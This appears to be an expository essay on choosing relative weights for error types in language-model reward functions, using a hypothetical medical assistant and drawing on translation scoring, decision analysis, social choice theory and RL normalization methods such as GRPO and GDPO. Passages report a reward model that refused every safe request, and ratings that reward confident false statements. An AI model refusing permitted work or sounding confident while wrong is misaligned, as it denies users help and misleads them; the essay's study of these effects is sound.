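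Lommel and colleagues suggest setting a pass mark for translations by asking how many minor errors a client would tolerate in 1,000 words, and how many major ones. Their example allows either 10 minor errors or 2 major ones, which implies that a major error counts as much as 5 minor ones, the usual ratio. If a client would tolerate 10 minor errors but only 1 major one, the ratio is 10, and the default weights would be wrong for that client.

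The answers can also depend on the length of the text. A large buyer of translations told Lommel and colleagues that one major mistranslation is enough to fail a one-page sample, but that three or four, rather than seven, are enough to fail a seven-page sample. Lommel and colleagues' explanation is that readers become more alert to errors after the first few. A developer should therefore ask about outputs roughly as long as those the model will write.

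### The penalty implied by a confidence threshold

For false statements, a developer can ask how sure the model should be before it answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose a scoring rule based on this. A correct answer gets 1 point, "I don't know" gets 0, and a wrong answer loses λ points. If the model has a probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is

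p − λ(1 − p)

This is positive when p is greater than λ/(1 + λ). To make the model answer only above a confidence of t, the developer sets λ/(1 + λ) equal to t, which gives

λ = t/(1 − t)

The penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 when t = 0.75 and 0.9/0.1 = 9 when t = 0.9. If a model is 80% sure of an answer, the expected score for giving it is 0.2 points under the first penalty and -1 point under the second. With no penalty for wrong answers, guessing always scores at least as well as admitting ignorance, and Kalai and colleagues blame this kind of scoring for many of models' false statements.

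The rule is useful because a doctor may find it easier to say how sure the assistant should be about a dosage than to quantify the harm of a wrong dosage. It becomes imprecise at high thresholds. The penalty roughly doubles from 49 at t = 0.98 to 99 at t = 0.99, and few people could say which threshold they want.

The penalty t/(1 − t) also assumes that saying "I don't know" does no harm. In medicine, a patient who gets no answer may take a guess or give up looking for help. If declining to answer loses c points, the penalty that keeps the confidence threshold for answering at t is (t + c)/(1 − t). With t = 0.9 and c = 1, the penalty for a wrong answer has to be 19 instead of 9. If it stays at 9, the model scores higher on average by answering whenever it is more than 80% sure.

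The threshold determines only how much a wrong answer counts relative to a correct one. The developer still needs an indifference judgment or an estimate of expected loss to decide how many padded answers are as bad as one wrong answer.

### Severity that depends on context

One objection to fixed severity weights is that the same error can be harmless in one place and disastrous in another. *Preliminary Stage*, part of a tutorial on MQM, notes that an error may be critical in one translation project and minor or neutral in another. Guidelines from Transius, a centre for translation studies at the University of Geneva, give the example of a punctuation mistake, which can be critical in a sensitive passage but have no significant effect elsewhere.

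This is a good argument against giving every false statement the same weight, but not against severity weights in general. Annotators can judge each error where it occurs, as they do in MQM, or physicians can write criteria for each conversation, as they did for HealthBench. If all false statements have the same weight, a model can improve its reward by removing the harmless ones, which may be the easiest to remove. Labelling each occurrence costs more, but it allows the training signal to penalize dangerous false statements more heavily.

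Contexts that differ only in overall strictness can use the same ratios between error weights. In an example from Lommel and colleagues, a client for legal translations accepts 5 penalty points per 1,000 words, while one for technical help between users accepts 28. Both count a major error as five minor ones. If lawyers care more about accuracy relative to style, the developer has to change the ratio between the weights for accuracy and style errors.

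### Disagreement between annotators

Annotators also disagree about severity, and in translation even the same annotator is inconsistent. Kocmi and colleagues asked MQM annotators to mark the same texts again after two months. Only 29% of the errors overlapped with one the same annotator had marked before, and 17% of the errors also had the same severity. The severity labels therefore matched for 58% of the overlapping errors. About two thirds of all labels were minor, so random labels in those proportions would have matched 56% of the time.

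Freitag and colleagues found that the totals were more consistent. The six annotators for each language pair had similar mixes of work. The strictest annotator's average penalty was 1.45 times the most lenient one's for English to German, and 1.79 times for Chinese to English.

Lommel and colleagues regard disagreement over single sentences as a property of language, since a text has more than one reasonable reading, and they report that trained annotators agree much better over larger samples. That is more reassuring for grading a long document than for training, because random labeling mistakes don't simply cancel out in training. If the weights are 1 for minor errors and 5 for major ones, and annotators swap the two labels 30% of the time, a truly minor error gets an average penalty of 2.2 and a major one 3.8. The model then learns from a ratio of about 1.7 instead of 5, however many answers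 the developer collects.

Pairwise comparisons may help, since they don't require annotators to agree on where "major" begins. A developer can also have several people label a sample of errors before training. If they can't reliably tell major from critical, merging the two levels, as Freitag and colleagues did, is reasonable for ranking translation systems. It would be a poor solution for the medical assistant, because the most dangerous errors would get the same weight as many lesser ones. It would be better to define the critical level by something annotators can check, such as whether the answer leaves out emergency advice for symptoms on a fixed list.

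### How bad and how likely

A severity label usually combines two judgments: how bad the harm would be and how likely it is. MQM, for example, defines an error as critical if it creates a *risk* of serious harm, but gives annotators no rule for combining the two. Suppose one error has a 1% chance of causing a loss of 1,000 and another is certain to cause a loss of 10. Their expected losses are the same. One annotator may still call the first error critical because the possible loss is large, while another may call it minor because the loss is unlikely.

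Mixing severity and probability in one label can also cause double counting. If annotators already gave lower severity labels to errors that rarely cause harm, and the developer then multiplies the weight by the probability of harm, unlikely harms count for too little. Asking about severity and probability separately avoids this. A clinician can say how bad the outcome would be if a patient acted on the false statement, and the developer can estimate from other evidence how often patients would do so. If the assistant is later used in a hospital where nurses check every answer, the developer can lower the probability without changing the severity rating.

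## Weighting by stakeholder judgment, stated or inferred

A single clinician judged one missed referral to be as bad as 125 padded answers. A patient who reads the answers on a phone might say 45. A developer who bases the weights on judgment therefore has to decide whose to use.

Users know how much padding bothers them but often can't tell that a statement is false. Some people affected by the assistant's errors never use it, such as emergency staff who see patients it referred needlessly. Clinicians can estimate the consequences of a missed referral, but they have no special authority on how much a patient should mind a long answer. The developer is responsible for the product but may have commercial reasons to prefer some errors to others. If a language model labels the criteria, as in the rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues, the labels reflect tradeoffs it learned in training, which no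 stakeholder has agreed to.

One sensible approach is to ask experts how likely an error is to cause a given outcome, and ask the people who would live with that outcome how bad it would be. But those people may disagree with one another.

### Agreeing on weights in a group

Parnell and Trainor describe a group procedure for setting weights. After an explanation of swing weights, each member spreads 100 points over the criteria. Members with unusual numbers explain their reasons, and the group votes again until it agrees on a ranking. Everyone then allocates the points again, following that ranking, and the analyst averages the results. The group discusses the remaining differences and repeats the last steps until it accepts the averages. The analyst records any remaining disagreement and later checks whether it affects the decision.

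Suppose a clinician, a patient and a product manager do this for the medical assistant, with swings of 2 missed referrals, 6 false statements and 50 padded answers. The patient first gives 45 points to missed referrals, 20 to false statements and 35 to padding. The other two rank false statements above padding, and after some discussion the patient accepts their order. The final vote is:

| | Missed referrals | False statements | Padding | Padded answers that count the same as one missed referral |
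|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 55 | 35 | 10 | 138 |
| Patient | 45 | 30 | 25 | 45 |
| Product manager | 50 | 30 | 20 | 63 |
| Average | 50 | 31.7 | 18.3 | 68 |

The clinician's exchange rate is three times the patient's, a difference lost in the average of 68. The agreed ranking also raised the average, which would have been 58 with the patient's first vote. The new figure is better if the patient changed the vote after learning how a false statement about a drug can hurt someone, but worse if the patient merely deferred to a doctor.

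Dividing 100 points is also difficult. Riabacke, Danielson and Ekenberg (2012), in *State-of-the-Art Prescriptive Criteria Weight Elicitation*, report that people who divide points are less consistent when they repeat the task than people who rate each criterion from 0 to 100, because they have to keep track of the points they have left. A developer can collect separate ratings and then scale them to total 100.

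The group may not need to agree on exact numbers. Pape notes in *Value of Agreement in Decision Analysis* that when workshop members score the options individually, the resulting ranges can rule out some options before any discussion. This helps a developer choose among finished models, but a reward function needs definite weights before training starts.

### Turning a ranking into weights

Groups agree on a ranking more easily than on precise weights, so analysts have devised formulas that convert one into the other. The best known is the *rank-order centroid*, which considers every set of weights that fits the ranking and takes the average. With N criteria, the weight of the one in position i is

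wᵢ = (1/N) × (1/i + 1/(i + 1) + … + 1/N)

For three criteria, this gives

w₁ = (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) / 3 = 0.611

w₂ = (1/2 + 1/3) / 3 = 0.278

w₃ = (1/3) / 3 = 0.111

The weights that fit the ranking form a triangle with corners at (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Averaging the three corners gives (11/18, 5/18, 1/9).

Suppose the group ranks the swing for missed referrals first, false statements second and padding third. Dividing these weights by the swings then gives a per-error ratio of about 138 : 21 : 1. This is close to the original clinician's 125 : 25 : 1, but only by luck, because the ranking implies only that one missed referral counts as much as at least 25 padded answers, with no upper limit. Rank sum, another common formula, weights the three swings 3 : 2 : 1, which makes one missed referral count as much as 75 padded answers.

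Barron and Barrett (1996), in *Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights*, compared three such formulas and found that centroid weights were the most accurate at identifying the best option. Danielson (2023), in *Surrogate Weight Research Directions in MCDA*, objects that centroid weights favour the top criterion, sometimes overwhelmingly, and reports that newer formulas, some of which Danielson helped to develop, do better. These tests are only partly relevant to training, because approximate weights can pick the best option from a short list even when their ratios are well off, whereas a model in training can increase one kind of error to reduce another wherever the ratios make that lower the combined loss.

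A group can also show how far apart the criteria are in importance. In a method Simos proposed in 1990, people sort cards for the criteria from least to most important and insert blank cards where the gap is larger. Alternatively, the group can start from the centroid weights and adjust them, as users can in SMART Vaccines, a priority-setting tool described by the National Academies.

### What an average hides

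Two groups can want opposite things. Suppose newly diagnosed patients think one omission is as bad as 8 padded passages, while nurses who consult the assistant between appointments think one padded passage is as bad as 2 omissions. The developer gives the two groups equal weight and averages their penalties. The result depends on what the developer makes equal for both groups before averaging:

| Made equal for both groups | Padded passages that count the same as one omission |
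|---|---|
| Penalty for one padded passage | 4.25 |
| Sum of the two penalties | 1.57 |
| Penalty for one omission | 0.94 |

The first method ranks an answer with three padded passages above one with a single omission, as the patients want. The other two methods reverse that order, as the nurses want. A group in which everyone agreed on 1.57 would produce the same weights as this divided one. If the developer can tell which kind of user is asking, separate weights for patients and nurses would serve both better than any average.

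A theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955 helps explain the table. Suppose that each person and the group rank uncertain prospects by their average utility, and that the group is indifferent between two prospects whenever every member is. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant. If each member's utility is a weighted sum of errors, the group's is too. This supports averaging, but the theorem doesn't determine how much each member's utility should count or how to put the utilities on a common scale. Making the penalty for a padded passage equal for everyone assumes that the passage harms a patient as much as a nurse. Giving everyone 100 points also assumes something about how their utilities compare.

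The theorem also requires everyone to use the same probabilities. If a clinician and a patient disagree about how often a missed referral leads to injury, they should try to settle that before combining their weights.

The difficulties are greater when stakeholders give only rankings. Suppose three people rank error types from worst to least bad. The first ranks them false statements, omissions, padding; the second, omissions, padding, false statements; and the third, padding, false statements, omissions. By two votes to one, false statements are worse than omissions, omissions are worse than padding, and padding is worse than false statements, so majority voting gives no overall ranking.

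Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that other voting rules can't fully escape such problems. He considered rules that turn every possible combination of individual rankings of three or more options into a complete and consistent group ranking. He required that the group prefer one option to another whenever everyone does, and that its ranking of two options depend only on how individuals rank those two. A rule can meet these conditions only by making one person a dictator, whose strict preferences always become the group's.

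Averaging points avoids Arrow's theorem because points contain more information than rankings, though only if one person's points are comparable with another's. Parnell and Trainor's procedure avoids it by asking people to talk until their rankings agree. That works when the disagreement comes from missing information, but patients and nurses who need different things may never agree.

### Two uses in designing rewards

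In *FGD-Align* (2026), Pan, Yu and colleagues apply group decision methods to preference data with several annotators and criteria. They turn each judgment into a range, so that "A is slightly better" becomes 0.6 to 0.8 with a central value of 0.7. They combine the annotators' ranges for each criterion, then combine the criteria, giving more weight to those on which annotators agree. The final number sets how strongly the training algorithm favours one answer over the other.

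On 200 pairs where annotators agreed, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way identified the preferred answer 90% of the time, compared with 79.5% for a standard method trained on majority votes. For pairs where annotators disagreed, Pan and colleagues used a score that is highest when the model considers both answers equally likely to be preferred. The trained model scored 0.921 and the untrained model 0.920. The training therefore improved accuracy without making the model overconfident, but the score doesn't measure whether the model preserved any particular minority view.

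Weighting criteria by how much annotators agree on them is also a questionable way to decide how much each error should count relative to the others. Annotators may agree more about padding than about accuracy because padding is easy to see and accuracy is hard to check. Padding would then get the larger weight, even though nobody had said it was worse than inaccuracy.

Verma, Boehmer and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Act*, use social choice to select a reward function for allocating scarce resources, such as those of a health programme. A language model writes many candidate functions from a request like "prioritize low-income and older beneficiaries". A separate program scores how well each candidate serves each part of the request, and the user chooses whether to maximize the sum, product or minimum of the scores. The voters are the parts of the request, not people, so the method doesn't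 reconcile stakeholders. But the user can see and change the rule that combines the goals, which is harder when a language model picks the function itself.

### Fitting weights to comparisons

A developer can also infer weights from people's choices between answers, much as Salomon and colleagues inferred the severity of health conditions. A common model is

log-odds of choosing A over B = Σ wₖ × (errors of type k in B − errors of type k in A)

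Suppose annotators compare two answers that differ only in that one contains a false statement, and they prefer the accurate one 88% of the time. When the only difference is a padded passage, they prefer the answer without it 62% of the time. The log-odds of these preferences are about 2 and 0.5, so one false statement counts as much as four padded passages.

As in the health surveys, this works only if people disagree more often about close cases. If every annotator slightly dislikes padding and always chooses the shorter answer, the fitted weight on padding becomes enormous. The developer should therefore include pairs that trade one error for another, such as a false statement against 5, 20 or 100 padded passages. Pairs where one answer is better in every respect reveal little about the ratio between the weights, since any positive weights rank them correctly.

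In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI added a weighted sum of features to the output of a reward model trained only on helpfulness, and fitted the weights to comparisons. For most features, a language model estimated the probability that a statement about the answer was true, such as "contains an apology" or "is judgmental toward the user". They used 18 to 23 features, depending on whether the right response was to comply, refuse briefly or decline with empathy.

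The researchers did not ask people to compare answers. For each prompt, a model generated four answers of known quality. If the prompt called for a refusal, these could be an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and one answer with the forbidden content. Written rules determined the ranking, and the researchers chose the weights that minimized the average over all ranked pairs of

max(0, 1 + R(worse answer) − R(better answer))

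where R is the total reward, including helpfulness. The loss is zero when the better answer leads by at least 1. If it leads by only 0.3, the loss is 0.7, and if it trails by 0.5, the loss is 1.5. With so few weights, the fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts for each type of response were enough.

Mu and colleagues then measured how often the total reward ranked a flawed answer above the ideal one. The error rate depended heavily on the language model that graded the features:

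| Right response | Error rate with the smallest grader | Error rate with the largest grader |
|---|---|---|
| Brief refusal | 5.18% | 0.28% |
| Empathetic refusal | 23.23% | 0.51% |
| Compliance | 32.67% | 1.52% |

They also set the weights by hand, from 1 for an ideal answer to −1 for one with forbidden content, and then multiplied them all by ten. This kept the ratios between the rules the same but made the rules count ten times as much relative to helpfulness. The figures below are for a medium-sized model. Two column headings in the original table appear to be swapped, so the figures here are labeled according to the text that accompanies it.

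| Weights | Answers without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused | Refusals in the ideal style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% |
| Set by hand | 96.2% | 90.3% | 2.9% |
| Set by hand, times ten | 98.6% | 87.7% | 67.5% |

The fitted weights gave the best balance, but the hand-set weights were safer. A developer who considers unsafe answers much worse than needless refusals could reasonably choose the last row.

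The fitting method can't make that choice, because the loss only requires each answer to score 1 point above the next one in the ranking. Bomb-making instructions have to score 1 point below a judgmental refusal, which has to score 1 point below an ideal refusal. The weights therefore reproduce a ranking without measuring how much worse one answer is than another. The ranking came from a policy that Mu and colleagues assume the relevant stakeholders had already discussed. They treat designing that policy as outside the scope of their work.

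### What an overall preference contains

The overall preferences collected for RLHF also contain weights, since each choice between two answers trades some errors against others.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tried to work out the weights people implicitly give to different errors when they rate a text. One set of annotators marked ten types of error in 900 texts, most of them written by language models, and another set rated the same texts from 1 to 5 overall. The researchers used regression to estimate how much each type of error lowered the overall rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, and much more than making false statements or misrepresenting information in the request.

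Four error types, including harmful content and poor grammar, got no weight. Each occurred in less than 1% of the texts, and the type of regression the researchers used sets small or uncertain effects to zero, so the result doesn't mean that people don't care about harm.

The low weight on false statements may mean that annotators don't mind them much, or that they don't notice them. If noticing a false statement lowers a rating by 10 points, but annotators notice only 30% of them, the average reduction is 3 points. Hosking and colleagues instructed models to write in a confident or a cautious tone, checked a sample of the answers themselves, and found that annotators had missed many false statements, especially in the confident answers. Training on such ratings rewards the model for sounding confident.

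The mix of comparisons can also act as a weight, even if nobody intended it to. Mu and colleagues trained a reward model on human safety data in which too few comparisons showed a refusal as the worse answer to a safe request. This had the same effect as deciding that needless refusals were harmless. The resulting model refused every safe request in their evaluation, although the safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training data. After they added examples of bad refusals, the model no longer refused everything.

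Recent papers each show part of what preference data contains. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) counts how often annotators mention qualities such as correctness when they explain a choice, but annotators may mention what is easy to put into words, and their explanations were only a sentence or two long. *WorldPM* (2025) separates the effects of style and content and finds that reward models rely less on style as they and their training data grow. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) identifies features inside a reward model, such as one for ethical considerations, and sorts them by whether they match or conflict with human preferences.

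An exchange rate requires the size of a feature's effect as well as its direction. A developer can estimate the rate directly by making two copies of an answer, inserting a false statement in one, and padding the other until the reward model scores them equally. That amount of padding is the reward model's exchange rate for that answer. Repeating this for many answers would show how much the rate varies.

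### When annotators disagree

An overall preference also combines the views of different people. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that standard preference learning combines them by ranking answers by *Borda count*, an answer's average probability of winning against the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs and a reward model that can give any score to any answer. In practice, these conditions hold only approximately.

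Suppose answer A is brief and has no emergency advice, B includes the advice, and C includes it but is padded. Three of five annotators are healthy and rank the answers A, B, C. The other two have heart disease and rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, for an average of 70%, so the reward model scores B highest. If the developer never collects answers like C, A beats B 60% to 40% and the model learns to leave out the advice. The relative weight of brevity and emergency advice therefore depends on which other answers are in the data, which violates Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives.

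The healthy annotators could also get the result they want by misreporting their preferences. If they rank C above B, the averages become 60% for A, 50% for C and 40% for B.

A comparison doesn't record how strongly someone prefers one response to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and prefer other content to information about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. The chatbot learns to leave the grants out, which is slightly better for most users and much worse for the students who need them. More data of the same kind wouldn't help. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that if an algorithm can't see which group each annotator belongs to, it can't always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone.

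The problem does not arise if the differences between annotators amount to similar random variation for every answer, because preference learning then gives the same ranking as average benefit. Giving less influence to extreme preferences can also help, since a few people with very strong views may want something dangerous. For medical errors, though, the people who really do have the most at stake are often a minority.

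The researchers also tested a dataset in which annotators judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. On prompts designed to get around safety training, a reward model trained on the helpfulness half preferred a harmful answer to a safe one 52.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for one trained on the harmlessness half and 25.1% for one trained on both. The developer of such a dataset sets a tradeoff between the two goals by deciding how many pairs of each kind to collect.

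They propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer to represent disagreement. Ranking answers by the low end of the range cut the rate from 25.1% to 13.4% in the better of two versions, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. The method doesn't require records of who made each judgment or by which standard. If the developer has those records, separate scores with explicit weights are easier to inspect and correct.

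### What a fixed list misses

Overall judgments have a large advantage over a list of weighted errors because a person who reads the whole answer can respond to unlisted faults and to combinations of faults, such as a false dosage without a referral. Mu and colleagues acknowledge that explicit rules are harder to write for subjective tasks, such as judging an essay, and suggest using rules for faults that are easy to define and human preferences for qualities like coherence. Their results give this suggestion some support. When they removed the helpfulness model for safety-related prompts and relied on the rules alone, the medium-sized model answered 91.3% of safe requests instead of 93.7%.

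Developers can also use overall judgments to check a weighted sum. When annotators prefer an answer that the sum ranks lower, the developer can point out the errors in both answers and ask again. If the annotators change their minds, they had probably missed something, and their original preference is a poor guide to the weights. If they don't, the weights may be wrong or the list of error types may be incomplete, and the annotators' reasons can help the developer tell which.

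## How score spread, judge noise and normalization change the weights

The weight a developer gives a criterion in the reward formula is its *nominal weight*. Its *effective weight* is the influence the criterion has on the ranking of answers or on the training update. The two can differ because a judge detects some faults more clearly than others, and because training algorithms rescale the rewards.

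### Gaps between good and bad answers

Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, studied rubrics in which a language model judges each criterion. The score is the logarithm of the judge's probability for "yes, the answer meets this criterion" divided by its probability for "no". For criterion k, the *reward gain* Δₖ is the average score of answers that really meet the criterion minus the average score of answers that don't. If the nominal weight is wₖ, meeting the criterion raises the expected reward by

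wₖΔₖ

With the small model Mistral-7B as the judge, the gains had a mean of 22.0 and a standard deviation of 9.3. When the nominal weights were equal, a criterion whose gain was one standard deviation above the mean counted about 2.5 times as much as one whose gain was one standard deviation below it.

Suppose a judge scores the medical assistant's errors as probabilities. Padded answers get an average score of 0.95 for padding and other answers get 0.05, a gap of 0.9. Missed referrals are harder to recognize, so answers that miss one average 0.5 and other answers average 0.2, a gap of 0.3. Multiplying the clinician's weights by these gaps reduces the effective weight of a missed referral from 50 to 15 and that of padding from 0.4 to 0.36. One missed referral then counts as much as about 42 padded answers instead of 125.

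To see how unequal gains affect rankings, Fan and colleagues compare two answers, i and j, where i meets more of the K criteria. With equal nominal weights, the difference between their rewards splits exactly into three parts:

Rᵢ − Rⱼ = B + G + E

B is what the difference would be if every criterion had the average gain. G is the effect of unequal gains and is positive when they favour answer i. E is the remaining variation in the judge's scores.

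For example, three criteria with gains of 2, 4 and 12 have an average gain of 6. If answer i meets the first two and answer j meets only the third, B is 2 and G is −4. Without noise, i scores 2 points lower than j, although it meets more criteria. If i meets the first and third and j meets only the second, G is +1.33 and i scores 3.33 points higher.

On PointRubric, a dataset with a correct label for every criterion, Mistral-7B's scores ranked 99.00% of pairs correctly when G was positive and 86.44% when it was negative. Some gap is inevitable because a negative G reduces the margin by definition. With a larger judge, Qwen3.6-27B, the figures were 98.08% and 94.25%, so using a better judge removed much of the gap.

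PointRubric also has official weights of 3 for hard criteria and 1 for soft ones. In a further test, Fan and colleagues treated the ranking by official weighted score as correct and used the same weights in the reward, with two judges and five ways of combining the scores. Overall, the official weights were no better than equal weights at reproducing the ranking they had defined. They ranked more groups of answers entirely correctly than equal weights did in four of the ten settings, fewer in four and the same number in two, and the differences were all below two percentage points. Weights that a small network learned from labelled examples did better than equal weights in nine settings.

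### Why equalizing the gaps made rankings worse

Fan and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, and it made the rankings less accurate. For each criterion, they subtracted the average score of failing answers and divided by the gain, so that failing answers averaged 0 and passing answers averaged 1. They computed these values from the correct labels, which a developer would rarely have. The share of groups that Mistral-7B ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.30% to 70.26%. On a second dataset, with 16 criteria per prompt, the larger judge's share fell from 36.99% to 21.95%.

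This is because dividing by the gain also rescales the noise. Suppose the scores on the three criteria above each vary randomly by about 3 points. Division reduces this noise to 1.5 on the criterion with a gain of 2, but to 0.25 on the one with a gain of 12. If the noise is independent across criteria, the criterion with a gain of 2, which the judge distinguishes least well, produces 78% of the random variance in the total.

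The experiment may overstate the damage. The researchers calculated each gain from the answers to a single prompt, and the second dataset had only six answers per prompt, so a gain could come out near zero by chance. A developer whose criteria recur across thousands of prompts, as missed referrals do, could estimate the gains much more precisely. But restoring the intended weights would still amplify the judge's mistakes on the criteria it assesses badly.

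Fan and colleagues limit extreme scores instead. For each group of answers, they divide all the scores into a low and a high cluster and find the median of each. They move any score outside the two medians to the nearer one, so that no single score has an outsized effect on the total. This raised Mistral-7B's share of fully correct rankings to 77.22%, and the larger judge's share on the second dataset to 42.12%. In the pairs they examined closely, it corrected 74 and introduced errors in 35. A model trained to write using the limited scores got 52.24 on a writing benchmark, compared with 45.83 for training on the raw scores and 43.32 without training.

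### How GRPO can cancel a weight

GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation can remove a weight altogether. This happens when only one error type varies within the group. Suppose one of eight answers has an error with weight w and the others have none:

- The rewards are −w once and 0 seven times, so the average is −w/8.
- The answer with the error is 7w/8 below the average.
- The standard deviation is w√7/8.
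- The answer's advantage is −(7w/8) ÷ (w√7/8) = −√7, or about −2.65.

The weight cancels, whatever its size. Software that uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by 7 instead of 8 when averaging the squared deviations, gives −2.47, again for every weight. With the clinician's weights of 50 for a missed referral and 0.4 for padding, the advantages are:

| Errors in a group of eight | Answer with the missed referral | Padded answer | Answers without errors |
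|---|---|---|---|
| One missed referral | −2.65 | – | +0.38 |
| One padded answer | – | −2.65 | +0.38 |
| One of each, in different answers | −2.65 | +0.36 | +0.38 |

The weights still have an effect when both errors occur in the same group, where the padded answer gets almost the same advantage as the flawless ones. But the ratio of 125 is lost between groups. A padded answer that is the only flawed answer in its group gets the same advantage as a missed referral that is the only flawed answer in its own.

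The same parameters produce all the model's answers, so updates that shorten ordinary answers could also remove advice from answers about emergencies. Most of the assistant's prompts don't describe emergencies, so groups in which only padding varies will be far more common than groups with a missed referral.

In *Plan-R1*, Tang, Kan and colleagues (2025) found this kind of problem in a system that plans routes for self-driving cars. They first trained it to imitate human drivers, then used GRPO with a reward for safety, comfort, speed compliance and progress. A collision reduced the reward to zero, so safety nominally had the highest priority. But nearly 80% of the groups contained no safety violation, and in those groups GRPO turned small differences in comfort into large advantages.

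Tang and colleagues compared ordinary GRPO with a version that subtracts the average but divides by the same constant in every group:

| Training | Collision avoidance | Progress | Overall score with reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 94.83 | 91.64 | 82.81 |
| With GRPO | 93.87 | 94.11 | 88.35 |
| With fixed scaling | 97.32 | 91.94 | 90.04 |

GRPO improved the overall score but made collisions slightly more common, as one would expect if the safety priority had been weakened. Fixed scaling reversed the increase in collisions but gave up some progress. All the driving was simulated. The change of scale also altered the size of the training updates, so the restored priorities may not explain the whole improvement.

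### Normalizing each reward separately

Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) proposed a different solution in *GDPO*. They begin with an example with two answers and two pass-or-fail rewards. If the first answer fails both and the second passes one, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. It gives the same advantages if the second answer passes both.

They first tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. On a tool-use task, the resulting model never produced the correct format, while ordinary GRPO produced it 76.33% of the time. This version differs from Tang and colleagues' method only by a constant, so whether it works probably depends on the task or the size of the updates.

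Their own method, GDPO, normalizes each reward within the group before adding them:

A = Σ wₖ × (rₖ − average of rₖ) / σₖ

where σₖ is the standard deviation of reward k in the group. The method then rescales the results across the whole batch. Because the weights multiply the scores after normalization, they no longer cancel. A lone missed referral would have 125 times the advantage of a lone padded answer, as the clinician intended.

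However, dividing by σₖ changes each reward's effective weight from wₖ to wₖ/σₖ. A binary error with rate p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.14 for missed referrals at 2% and 0.49 for padding at 60%. Normalizing across a batch with these error rates would therefore raise the weight of missed referrals relative to padding 3.5-fold, from the clinician's ratio of 125 to 437. GDPO uses the spread within each group, so the increase varies between groups. If one of eight answers misses a referral and five are padded, the increase is about 1.5-fold.

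In large groups, dividing by the spread makes training minimize 2 × arcsin(√p) for a binary error instead of the error rate p. Reducing an error rate from 2% to zero then counts seven times as much as reducing it from 60% to 58%. Focal Reward does the opposite and gives rare errors less weight. The extra weight from dividing by the spread suits missed referrals, but a rare spelling mistake gets the same increase.

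A weight in GDPO is therefore closer to a swing weight than to a per-error weight, because it gives the value of moving a score by one standard deviation. To convert the clinician's weights, the developer can multiply each by the standard deviation of its score. With the batch figures, the weights become 50 × 0.14 = 7 for missed referrals and 0.4 × 0.49 = 0.196 for padding, a ratio of about 36. The developer would have to repeat the calculation as the error rates changed, or keep each standard deviation fixed at its initial value.

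GDPO seems to train better than GRPO. In the tool task, it raised average accuracy over five runs from 30.18% to 32.81%, and the share of correctly formatted outputs from 76.33% to 80.66%. Both rewards had the same nominal weight, so this comparison doesn't test whether training with GDPO reflects a developer's priorities.

*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) used the same approach at Apple to train models that describe images. They object to adding the rewards before normalizing them because every combination with the same total then gets the same advantage. That objection is weak if the weights reflect how the developer wants to trade one error against another. If one false statement is as bad as 25 padded passages, an answer with either *should* get the same advantage. The better argument for GDPO is that it keeps weights from cancelling between groups.

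### Changing a weight with little effect

Liu and colleagues also tested whether changing the reward weights changes a model's behavior. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B to solve mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and tried weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 on length.

Lowering the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed the model's behaviour. On problems from the AIME competition, the share of answers over the limit shifted by 0.4 and 0.2 percentage points with GRPO, and by 1.3 and 0.6 points with GDPO. Before training, 85.6% of the answers were too long. Lowering the weight from 0.75 to 0.5 didn't consistently produce more long answers. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly made the model exceed the limit more often on these problems.

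According to Liu and colleagues, the model learns to satisfy the length reward first at almost any weight because writing less is much easier than solving harder problems. Giving the length reward only to correct answers made the effect of the weights more predictable.

Normalization may also be part of the explanation. With GRPO, the weight on length cancels in every group where the answers are all correct or all wrong. With GDPO, the effective weight on length rises as long answers become rarer within a group, which partly offsets any cut to the nominal weight. The model may also be able to shorten most answers without losing accuracy, in which case a wide range of weights would lead to the same behaviour. Under any of these explanations, halving a nominal weight may have no effect.

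### Equal variance and equal say

Moral philosophers have considered similar scaling for people unsure which moral theory is true. Each theory's values can measure how much better one option is than another, but their unit is arbitrary, so there is no obvious way to add values from different theories. William MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, propose rescaling the theories so that each theory's values across the options have the same variance. They tentatively argue that this is the best way to give every theory an "equal say".

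Their argument supports normalizing across all the decisions a person might face, because normalizing within each decision separately can produce cycles, in which A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A.

GDPO normalizes within each group, so it can produce the same kind of cycle. With two answers in a group, every score becomes −0.71 or +0.71, however large the original difference was. If the weights are equal, the answer that leads on more criteria wins. This is majority voting with the criteria as voters, and it can produce a cycle for the same reason as the three people's conflicting rankings of error types. A developer can avoid this by calculating each criterion's standard deviation once, from a large sample of typical prompts, and using it for every group. The total is then a weighted sum with fixed weights, which can't produce a cycle.

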